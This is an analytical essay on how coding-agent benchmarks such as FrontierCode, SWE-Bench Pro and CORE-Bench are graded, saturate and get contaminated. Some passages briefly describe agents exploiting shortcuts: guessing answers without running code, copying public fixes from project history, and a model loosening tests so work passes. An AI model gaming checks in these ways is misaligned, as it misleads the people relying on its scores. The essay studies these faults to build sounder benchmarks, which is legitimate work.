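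Partial credit is one way to avoid giving every agent a zero on hard tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit and a score from 0 to 100%. For instance, an agent that rewrites most of the version-control program git can score higher than one that barely starts.

### Scores without a fixed maximum

AlgoTune (2025), a benchmark co-authored by Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, gives an agent a working numerical program to speed up while keeping its answers correct. The score is the speed-up, which has no preset maximum, unlike a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. If the original takes ten seconds and the new version takes two, the speed-up is 5. A better agent might reach 8, and nobody has to define the best possible result in advance.

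Speed-ups still have a limit, because a program must at least read its input and write its answer. Once several agents find the same efficient method, their scores will be almost equal. Speed-ups are also hard to summarise. If an agent leaves one program unchanged and makes another 100 times faster, its mean speed-up is 50.5, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slower result, is about 2. A user can't learn from either figure how much faster the agent would make a typical program.

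The SWE-bench team introduced CodeClash in November 2025 as a test of models as "goal (not task) oriented developers". Each agent writes a program that plays a game against the other agents' programs. After each round, the agents can read the results and improve their code. No list of tests defines a correct program, and the contest becomes harder as the opponents improve.

A contest can therefore separate strong agents as long as one of them tends to win. But an agent that wins 60% of its games against a weak opponent may be worse than one that wins 40% against a strong opponent, and a contest between two poor programs still produces a winner. Statistical models of contests, such as the Rasch model, can estimate only differences in ability. To compare agents from different years, the organiser needs a fixed opponent. Once every new agent beats that opponent every time, that comparison is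 saturated.

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used published research as a fixed baseline for agents. For almost every task, they took the code that accompanied a computer-science paper, deleted the paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. An agent has five hours, during which it can submit patches to a separate judge and receive scores on a development set. It then chooses one final patch, which the judge tests on cases the agent hasn't seen.

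One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the time the original code takes, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow limits. An exact copy of the original code would be too slow, so memorizing it isn't enough to pass. This is a good safeguard against contamination, though a model could still benefit from having read the paper.

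The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks in October 2026, and every agent failed another 16. At least one other agent passed each of the remaining four. The authors' code sets a fixed standard, so the pass rate can saturate, as on any other benchmark. Mang and colleagues also report how far each agent scores above or below it. This margin can still distinguish between agents that pass, but it is harder to interpret.

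The researchers' case studies show what the scores miss. In one task, a client looks up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a group of values in each reply with two checksums, an idea from systems that rebuild failed disks. This reduced the data sent by far more than any other passing solution did, but GPT-6.1 Sol's score was slightly higher. The researchers noticed the idea only when they read the code. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with a circuit that was fast but among the largest, because the score ignores size. Most attempts that beat the original's overall score still failed on at least one measure or test case.

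Mang and colleagues also place agents and tasks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. They arbitrarily set the zero point at Kimi K2.7's ability. The scale can show that one agent is stronger than another, but users still have to look at the tasks to find out whether an agent can do a particular job.

### Cost and useful life

Ofir Press thinks every benchmark saturates and that the solution is to keep building new ones. He has done so himself, as an author of ProgramBench and an adviser on FrontierCS 2. Terminal-Bench's maintainers agree that benchmarks need renewal but prefer to update one continuously, because building each from scratch is so difficult. Both approaches depend on how much the tasks cost to make and run, and how long they stay useful.

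Running these benchmarks has become expensive. In the June results for *DeepSWE v1.1*, Claude Fable 5 scored 70% at an average cost of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 67% at $7.23. At those prices, the usual four runs of all 113 tasks cost about $9,800 for Claude Fable 5 and $3,300 for GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI's list of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results includes a $9,600 run that scored 12.4% and a $1,300 run that scored 11.2%. Desai and colleagues report that a single SWE-Marathon attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set of tests can cost tens of thousands. They recommend using it occasionally because developers can't afford to run it after every change.

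ProgramBench cost much less to run with some models. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $3.81 per task, or about $760 for all 200. New ProgramBench tasks also take little human work, because agents do most of the conversion of a public program into a test, whereas SWE-Marathon's tasks were written and repeatedly repaired by hand. But audits of older benchmarks found many faults in tasks collected largely automatically, and checking for those faults takes much of the time that automation saves.

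The high price per run matters more because hard benchmarks don't stay hard for years. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired version rose from below 65% to 92.8% in ten months, and scores on the newer tasks rose from 34% to 67% in five months. If a test costs $10,000 per model and separates the leaders for only a year, large developers can easily afford it, but many university groups can't run it often enough to check the developers' scores. Fewer repeated runs also mean larger statistical errors, especially for tests with only 20 to 70 tasks.

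Of these approaches, replacing old tasks with harder and more varied ones has the clearest support from the scores. Six models that were almost tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were up to 38 points apart on version 4. DeepSWE supports writing original tasks, mainly because its early scores can't have come from remembered fixes. The case for much longer tasks is more mixed. SWE-Marathon exposed failures that short tasks would miss, but it measures them imprecisely, and ProgramBench's main score couldn't rank any of the models at launch. Relative scores are most useful alongside a pass rate, as in FrontierCS 2. The pass rate shows whether each agent met the standard, and the relative scores can separate two agents that both did.

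## Grading more than whether the tests pass

Benchmark designers can also make a benchmark harder without larger tasks by setting a higher standard for each solution. The code may have to suit the project, leave unrelated parts alone and come with useful tests. Maintainers of open-source projects apply these standards when deciding which changes to merge into the official code, and they can reject a change that passes every test.

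### What maintainers thought of passing changes

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, estimates how often maintainers would reject code that passes the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others maintain Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

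The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and didn't know whether an agent or a person had written a change. METR told them the changes had passed automated tests, since they couldn't run the projects' usual checks on such old code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, and it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind; both steps helped the agents.

Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR included 47 of the human-written reference solutions among the models' changes. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

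On average, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the pass rate, or 24.2 points after adjustment. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment, though these averages imply a figure nearer 40%.

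The 68% baseline has a standard error of almost 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. But the gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, more than four standard errors lower, so inconsistent reviewing can't explain it. Bias is harder to rule out, because the human solutions were already in the projects' code and a maintainer who recognised one may have approved it more readily. That would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse.

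The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two are the kind of false pass that Yu and colleagues found by adding tests. The third includes working code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality, which the SWE-bench score doesn't measure.

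The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap there could reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The evidence that merge rates improved more slowly than pass rates was already weak at the time of the study. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference between the two trends was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

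### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition's FrontierCode gives agents some of the instructions that were missing from METR's study. Each prompt combines a short task description with the project's own guidelines on tests, formatting and style. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released on 8 June. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The reference solutions are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but the tasks are harder for agents.

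For every task, the maintainer wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Blocking criteria cover anything that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated code. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability, which the maintainer would like but not insist on. The score works as follows:

score = 0, if the solution fails any blocking criterion

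score = weight of the criteria it meets / total weight, otherwise

Suppose the blocking criteria carry 70 of 100 points. A solution that meets all of them and half of the rest, by weight, scores 85%. A solution that misses one blocking criterion scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. The pass rate is the share of solutions that meet all the blocking criteria, regardless of the other criteria.

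The non-blocking criteria add little to the difficulty. Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.6% of the time on the full set and scored 53.8%, so its average passing solution earned about 93% of the points.

Graders check some criteria with ordinary hidden tests, or with commands that build the project and check its formatting. They also use four less common methods:

- **Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code.** The tests must fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code can't detect the fault. This works well for bug fixes. For new features it shows less, since a test that calls a new function will fail on the old code whatever else it checks.
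- **Limits on scope.** The maintainer can restrict which files an agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also judge whether an edit stays inside a particular function.
- **Tests adapted by a model.** A tool called mutagent edits the tests, or the code around them, to match the names and wording the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. This could have saved a correct Pylint solution that didn't use the name `get_annotation`.
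- **Rubrics graded by a model.** A language model reads the change alongside an instruction from the maintainer and gives it a mark, which must reach a set threshold. Maintainers use this for qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether the code follows the project's usual design.

Adapting tests is risky because the model may change a test so that it no longer catches a real failure. This sometimes happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that appeared sound. Mutagent has a narrower job, but Lu and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for it.

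Cognition checked the rubrics for flaws before using them. Each task's author wrote a lazy or deliberately wrong solution and tried to get it accepted, then wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference and checked that it passed. Cognition's agent, Devin, looked for other ways to cheat. The author also had to write four solutions with scores spread between 0 and 100%, to show that the rubric could distinguish good work from better work. Cognition researchers reviewed every task and solved a random selection themselves.

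Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors. In one place they describe this as the reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all misclassifications. The two could differ a lot, since Datacurve's audit found that most of Pro's errors were false fails. The 81% figure also comes from the company that built the benchmark.

### A solution that works and scores zero

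One published task shows what a blocking criterion can add to a test. A C++ program in the jsonschema repository prints warnings in many places. Its maintainer wants all of them to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. In C++, `<<` sends text to an output stream, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error.

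Replacing a one-line warning is easy, but some warnings have several lines. The rubric requires the whole message to go through one call, as in this shortened version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so testing the output won't reveal the difference. But if the maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of Claude's message would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line wouldn't help, because it would print the prefix twice.

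The criterion is reasonable, since the new function is meant to control all warnings from one place. Making it a blocking criterion is more debatable, because a reviewer would probably leave a comment and the contributor could fix the problem in a few minutes. FrontierCode doesn't allow for that exchange, so Claude's solution gets the same score as code that doesn't compile.

### Scores from June to October

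Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported the setting with the best average. On Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 13.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main, the 100 hardest tasks, and 51.8% on all 150.

Because each set contains the one before it, these scores also show roughly how the models did on each third of the benchmark:

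| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

The low headline score depended on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 was already close to the maximum on the easiest third, even with the stricter grading. The middle third separated the two models best, by 27 points. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used these same models' results, the Diamond scores would be low partly because they had selected tasks on which those models had been unlucky.

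The 13.4% record lasted one day. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3% on Diamond, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also reported that the model beat every other frontier model on FrontierCode even at medium effort. The jump shows that a low score at launch may be a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will stay hard. It doesn't show that anyone had trained for the test, since Fable 5 was presumably close to finished before the benchmark came out.

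Cognition then revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists only the 100-task and 150-task sets for the new version. Agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the solution.

Version 2.0 followed on 27 October. Cognition drew its tasks from 55% more repositories and added new kinds of work, including performance improvements and security patches. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria.

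Every model's score fell, but by very different amounts. The last column below roughly estimates what each score would have been if only the number of blocking criteria had changed. Each estimate is the old score raised to the power 1.43, which treats the scores as pass rates and assumes that the criteria are independent and equally hard.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | With 43% more criteria alone |
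|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 31% |

The extra criteria alone could account for the top two models' drops. The other six lost more than that, perhaps because they did worse on larger changes or the new kinds of work. A solution that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others, so adding criteria would lower the scores by less than the estimate, leaving more of the six models' losses to explain.

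Each model was tested on both versions, so the drops don't mean that the models got worse. They also don't measure how much the models had memorised or adapted to version 1.1, because Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the grading at the same time. Regrading the 2.0 solutions with only the kinds of criteria used in 1.1 would separate the effect of the stricter grading from that of the harder tasks.

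SWE-2's score fell 26 points, but Kimi K3's fell by about as much and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by nearly as much. Neither of those models comes from Cognition, so the size of the drop is not strong evidence that Cognition chose the version of SWE-2 that happened to suit its own benchmark. SWE-2 did do worse than its earlier score would suggest, though. Judging by Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, the models just below and above it on version 1.1, it should have scored about 35% on version 2.0, 11 points more than it did.

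Chance could explain much of those 11 points. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, which includes its own runs of version 2.0, lists 132 tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 24% has a standard error of up to 4 points, and SWE-2's score on the older test had an error at least as large. SWE-2 also fell from first place to well behind the leaders when Terminal-Bench introduced harder tasks. A weakness on larger or less familiar work could explain both results, and so could development that focused too closely on the older tests.

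Version 2.0 separates the models much better than version 1.1, with the eight scores spanning almost 28 points, compared with 11 before. But the 2.7-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from these scores which model is best.

### Whether a rubric is more than one person's taste

A model can write correct code and still lose marks because one maintainer dislikes its style. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that Cognition's review process doesn't solve this problem, because it only moves the decision about what counts as good code from one person to a group of maintainers and researchers. On this view, the process makes the judgement more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective.

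A rubric based on one reviewer's decisions could fail a good deal of acceptable work. In METR's study, experienced maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. They disagreed much less about how close the code was to being ready, rating about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. When METR counted every agent change above that level as a success, the adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was about the same. Taste therefore had a large effect on final decisions about human code, but it didn't explain why agents did worse.

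Those final decisions are especially important under FrontierCode's score rule, because a criterion based on taste can reduce a solution's score to zero if it is blocking, but has little effect otherwise. Requiring authors to test a different valid solution helps, though an author is unlikely to think of every reasonable design. It would be better to have a second maintainer of the same project review the solutions without seeing the rubric. If the two maintainers usually agreed on which solutions to merge, the rubric would reflect the project's standards. Lu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

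They also don't report how often the changes that maintainers merged would pass. Cognition found faults in many of those changes while preparing the tasks, and the reference solution differs from the project's merged change in 60% of tasks in version 1.0 and 80% in version 2.0. Correcting the references makes the grading more reliable, but it may also set a higher standard than human contributors had to meet. Without a human baseline like METR's, readers can't tell from a score of 45.5% how far Claude Opus 5.5 is from an ordinary contributor.

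A related dispute is whether tests should cover requirements that the prompt leaves out. OpenAI's audits counted such tests as faults, whereas FrontierCode includes some on purpose. Its version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement from the project. A programmer can find a second copy of a bug by searching the code, but can't deduce the exact name another programmer gave a new function. Many cases fall in between, such as the `LOG_WARNING()` criterion, which an agent can infer from the purpose of the function even though the output gives no sign that anything is wrong. Cognition's researchers themselves tried only a random subset of the tasks, so some criteria may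 still be too demanding.

### Grading other parts of the job

Scale AI's SWE Atlas grades work that bug-fixing benchmarks mostly leave out. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) describes 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write missing tests or reorganise code. No system had reached 50% on any of the three parts by May 2026. In the reorganising tasks, most models kept the existing tests passing but missed some places that needed the same change, or left unused code behind. In the test-writing tasks, the most common fault was a test that also passed on broken code. FrontierCode's check on the unfixed code is meant to catch the same fault.

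Siegel also reports that models were two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three tries as to solve it all three times. He treats this as a sign of unreliability, but it also shows that much of the difficulty lies in particular tasks: models solve some almost every time and others almost never. If every task had a 45% chance of success on each try, models would solve 83% of tasks at least once and only 9% every time, a ratio of about nine rather than two to three.

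### Measuring more on the same tasks

Stricter rubrics change what counts as a pass, but they still produce a single score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that developers retire benchmarks too early because they look only at accuracy. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, gets the code to run and answers questions about the results. Besides accuracy, they examined six things: whether the tasks measure the intended skill, whether success carries over to other fields, how reliable the agents are, what they cost, how much the harness matters and how much the agents help people.

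Nadgir and colleagues first checked the tasks, using a language model and reading the agents' logs themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 were affected. For example, one task asked for the label of the blue line in a chart. An agent could guess it without running the paper's code, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Weaker agents had rarely exposed such problems because they usually got stuck installing software. The researchers removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks in version 1.1.

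Removing the shortcuts didn't lower the top scores. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four entries each missed one. This suggests that leading agents could do the work without the shortcuts. However, each task is worth 2.6 points, so the benchmark can't rank these agents.

To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers tested 12 configurations of Codex on 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the saturation carries over too, because the top five don't differ significantly. But their statistical test is very cautious. It treats the 19 tasks as about four independent ones, and even a gap of almost 29 points would not have been significant. They also removed five faulty tasks, but they looked for faults only in tasks that these configurations had failed. This tends to raise scores,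 because any faulty task that an agent passed stays in. The high scores are still good evidence that the agents' skill wasn't limited to the original fields, but they can't show whether performance dropped slightly.

To test reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of only 32%. None was clearly better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they succeeded in the end. A user therefore couldn't save time by checking only the answers an agent doubted.

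GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. For someone who has to run thousands of similar jobs, knowing this cost difference is more useful than knowing which agent solved one more task.

The harness had the largest effect. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source harness. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, scoring 100%, compared with 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task and the others allowed 45 minutes. In one case, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had computed the right answer but ran out of time before submitting it. But the time limits can't explain GPT-5.4's result, because it did much worse in CORE-Agent despite having more time.

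Judging from the logs, one reason may be how agents responded when the paper's code failed. Some found the cause and repaired it, while others wrote their own version instead. Direct repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents in Codex made direct repairs in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Updating a harness can also change results. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, which ran fewer commands and wrote much less text.

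Finally, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They worked alone in 25 sessions and could use GPT-5.4 in Codex in the other 25. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, since five of the sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person started it. But the participants also wrote the study and knew when they had help, which could have affected how hard they worked. They had no independently verified results to check against, so the study measures speed better than correctness.

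These findings support collecting more information about agents, but only partly support keeping an old benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues needed new tasks to test other fields and different papers to measure the help people received. Once repaired, the original tasks remain most useful for comparing costs and harnesses. They are much less useful for detecting new abilities because the best agent already solves all 39.

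## The same agents on public and private tasks

SWE-Bench Pro includes both published tasks and tasks from companies' private code, so the same agents can be compared on both. Four agents tested in one harness in 2026 scored 5 to 16 points lower on the private code. Memory may account for part of that drop, since a model can't have memorised the fix for code that never left a company. But the private tasks also come from different projects and may have different instructions and tests, which could affect the scores too.

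### The three parts of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories bought from startups | Scores only |

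Each task comes from a past code change and its tests, as in SWE-bench. Experts then wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests call new functions, the names of those functions.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. Anyone may use and change such code, but whoever distributes a changed version has to publish it under the same licence. Deng and colleagues expected this to keep the code out of the training data of companies that sell closed models. This works only if those companies believe the licence could bind them and filter out every copy of the code. On Hacker News, one of the benchmark's authors called the licence rule "a best attempt at decontamination" and said that only the commercial part offered real decontamination. OpenAI's probe and Anthropic's own screens later found signs that models remembered some of the public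 tasks.

The held-out part is less private than the commercial part, because its projects and their fixes are on the public internet and only the choice of tasks is secret. A model could have memorized a held-out fix from the project's code, but no outside developer could tune an agent on the held-out tasks. If agents did better on the public part than on the held-out part, exposure to the benchmark would be a likely reason. Scale AI reserves the held-out part for its own analysis and, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page, won't include the results in the public leaderboards.

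### Scores on the public and commercial parts

The 2025 scores below come from the original paper. Those agents ran in the SWE-agent harness, with at most 50 turns on the public tasks and apparently the same limit on the commercial ones. The 2026 scores are the newest from Scale AI's standardised tests, which use mini-swe-agent. The last column gives the gap with a 95% margin of error. The margin accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen, but not in which projects were chosen.

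| Model | Tested | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
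| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The 61.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, comes from Scale Labs' public leaderboard. The 51.5% and the other 2026 commercial scores come from Morph, which read them from Scale AI's private leaderboard on 14 September.

All eight models did worse on the commercial code, though for three of them the drop is small enough to be chance. Their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because they all attempted the same tasks. If the startups' tasks happened to be harder, all eight scores would fall.

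Much larger drops appear when the two scores come from different test conditions. In Morph's table, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the public part and 9.1% on the commercial part, a fall of almost 34 points. But the 42.7% comes from a run with looser limits. With at most 50 turns and $2 per task, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the same public tasks, so about 25 of the 34 points are due to the limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 46.1% to 32.2%, but its public run used mini-swe-agent and its commercial run used the earlier harness.

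The models with the highest public scores have no commercial score. Morph lists a public score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, a figure Anthropic reported from its own harness. Scores on the repaired public tasks can't be compared with commercial scores from before the repair.

Morph advises anyone choosing a model for a private codebase to use the commercial column. It is probably a better guide than the public one, but 18 startups are a narrow sample of company code. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses organisations whose work spans many repositories and several languages, and whose tests are too slow to run in full after every change. In Jarmak's view, each of these organisations has to test the assumption that results from single-repository benchmarks apply to it.

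### Other reasons for a lower private score

In its launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI took the drop in scores as evidence that private code gives "a more realistic measure of generalization". *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) interprets the same kind of gap in an agent competition more cautiously. It treats a large difference between an entry's public and private scores as a sign of overfitting, but calls the link associative because the organisers couldn't rerun the entries with one feature changed at a time.

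Differences in instructions alone can produce a gap of this size. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names from the public tasks, leaving only the problem statement, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Both drops are larger than the same models' drops from public to commercial code. The code and tests hadn't changed, so memory of the projects can't explain the drops. If the commercial instructions were slightly less complete than the public ones, that would lower the commercial scores.

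Private benchmarks often have shorter instructions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tests its own coding models on a private set called CursorBench. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median task description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark, deliberately uses short messages. It compares a 6,008-character Pro instruction, which names about 39 functions, files and other code symbols, with a 639-character message that names none. A model may therefore score lower on CursorBench than on Pro because the instructions give it less help.

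The projects differ too. Deng and colleagues found public repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the tasks and others where some models solved more than half. Models also did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript, so the commercial score would be lower if the startups wrote mostly TypeScript. If an agent's pass rate varied between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 11 public projects would typically differ from the average over 18 commercial ones by 5.7 points by chance, which is more than half of a 10-point gap. This would be true even with unlimited tasks from each project.

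Faulty tests could also produce a gap between public and commercial scores. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, but its audit didn't cover the commercial ones. Suppose 30% of the public tasks and 45% of the commercial tasks are broken, and no agent can pass a broken task. An agent that solves 75% of the sound tasks in each part would then score 52.5% on the public part and about 41% on the commercial part, an 11-point gap even if it had memorized nothing.

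Some agents may also have copied the public fixes from the project's history or from GitHub. A startup's private fixes aren't on GitHub, so network access helps an agent find fixes only for the public tasks. When CAIS blocked access to both sources, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a bare harness, almost 9 points below its score on Scale AI's leaderboard. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points above its leaderboard score, so the blocked access can't be the only difference between the two set-ups.

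### Comparing two generations of models

Measuring how the gap changes from an older model to a newer one removes some of these differences. The calculation is the same as in the earlier comparison of old and new tasks, with private tasks in place of new ones.

Suppose an older model, trained before the public tasks came out, scores 50% on them and 40% on a private set. The release of the benchmark can't have caused that 10-point gap. A newer model, trained after the release, scores 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. If harder tasks, poor documentation or broken tests lower both models' private scores by the same amount, they can't explain the extra 10 points. Exposure to the published tasks is an obvious possible explanation. With only the newer model's scores, we couldn't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of these other differences.

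But the score gap can vary even when the difference in difficulty is fixed. Suppose instead that the older model scores 20% on public tasks and 10% on private ones, while the newer model scores 60% and 40%. The gap again grows by 10 points, but the newer model's greater ability explains all of that growth. In the Rasch model, private tasks that are 0.81 units harder than the public ones produce exactly these four scores, if the tasks within each set are equally difficult. For the first example, the Rasch model predicts that the newer model would score 60% on public tasks. The newer model scored 70%, so 10 points remain unexplained.

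The Pro scores allow a rough version of this comparison. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, the month before the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out after it. The gap between public and private scores grew from 10.2 points for GPT-5 to 15.7 for GPT-5.4, but in Rasch units it was 0.63 for both. For the Claude models, it fell from 0.30 to 0.19 Rasch units. Neither pair shows any sign that releasing the tasks raised the newer models' public scores. This evidence is weak because each change has a 95% margin of about 0.45 units, or about 11 points on the public part for GPT-5.4, so a fairly large effect is still possible.

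The comparison also assumes that the newer model improved equally on both kinds of task. Training it on other open-source bug fixes would widen the gap even if it had never seen a benchmark task, while training it on a lot of company code would narrow the gap and could hide real contamination. The comparison also misses any exposure that both generations share, because that cancels out along with the difference in difficulty. GPT-5 may already have been trained on the public projects' code and some of their fixes, and the change in the gap would not reveal it.

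### Building private tasks to match the public ones

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by making the private tasks as similar as possible to the public ones from the start. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private set of school-level math word problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to match the public set GSM8k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own text also tended to have larger drops. This correlation strengthens the case for contamination, because a small difference in difficulty between the two sets wouldn't explain it.

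*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) added a check that the new questions matched the public ones. It compared 20 models' scores on one category of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, with their scores on new questions written to mirror that category. Before the comparison, the new set had to pass four tests of whether it could be distinguished from the original. The paper also included figures for how often three of the models could reproduce benchmark text exactly. All three had substantial gaps between their two scores, but the models that reproduced more text didn't clearly have larger gaps. Three models are too few to establish whether the two are related.

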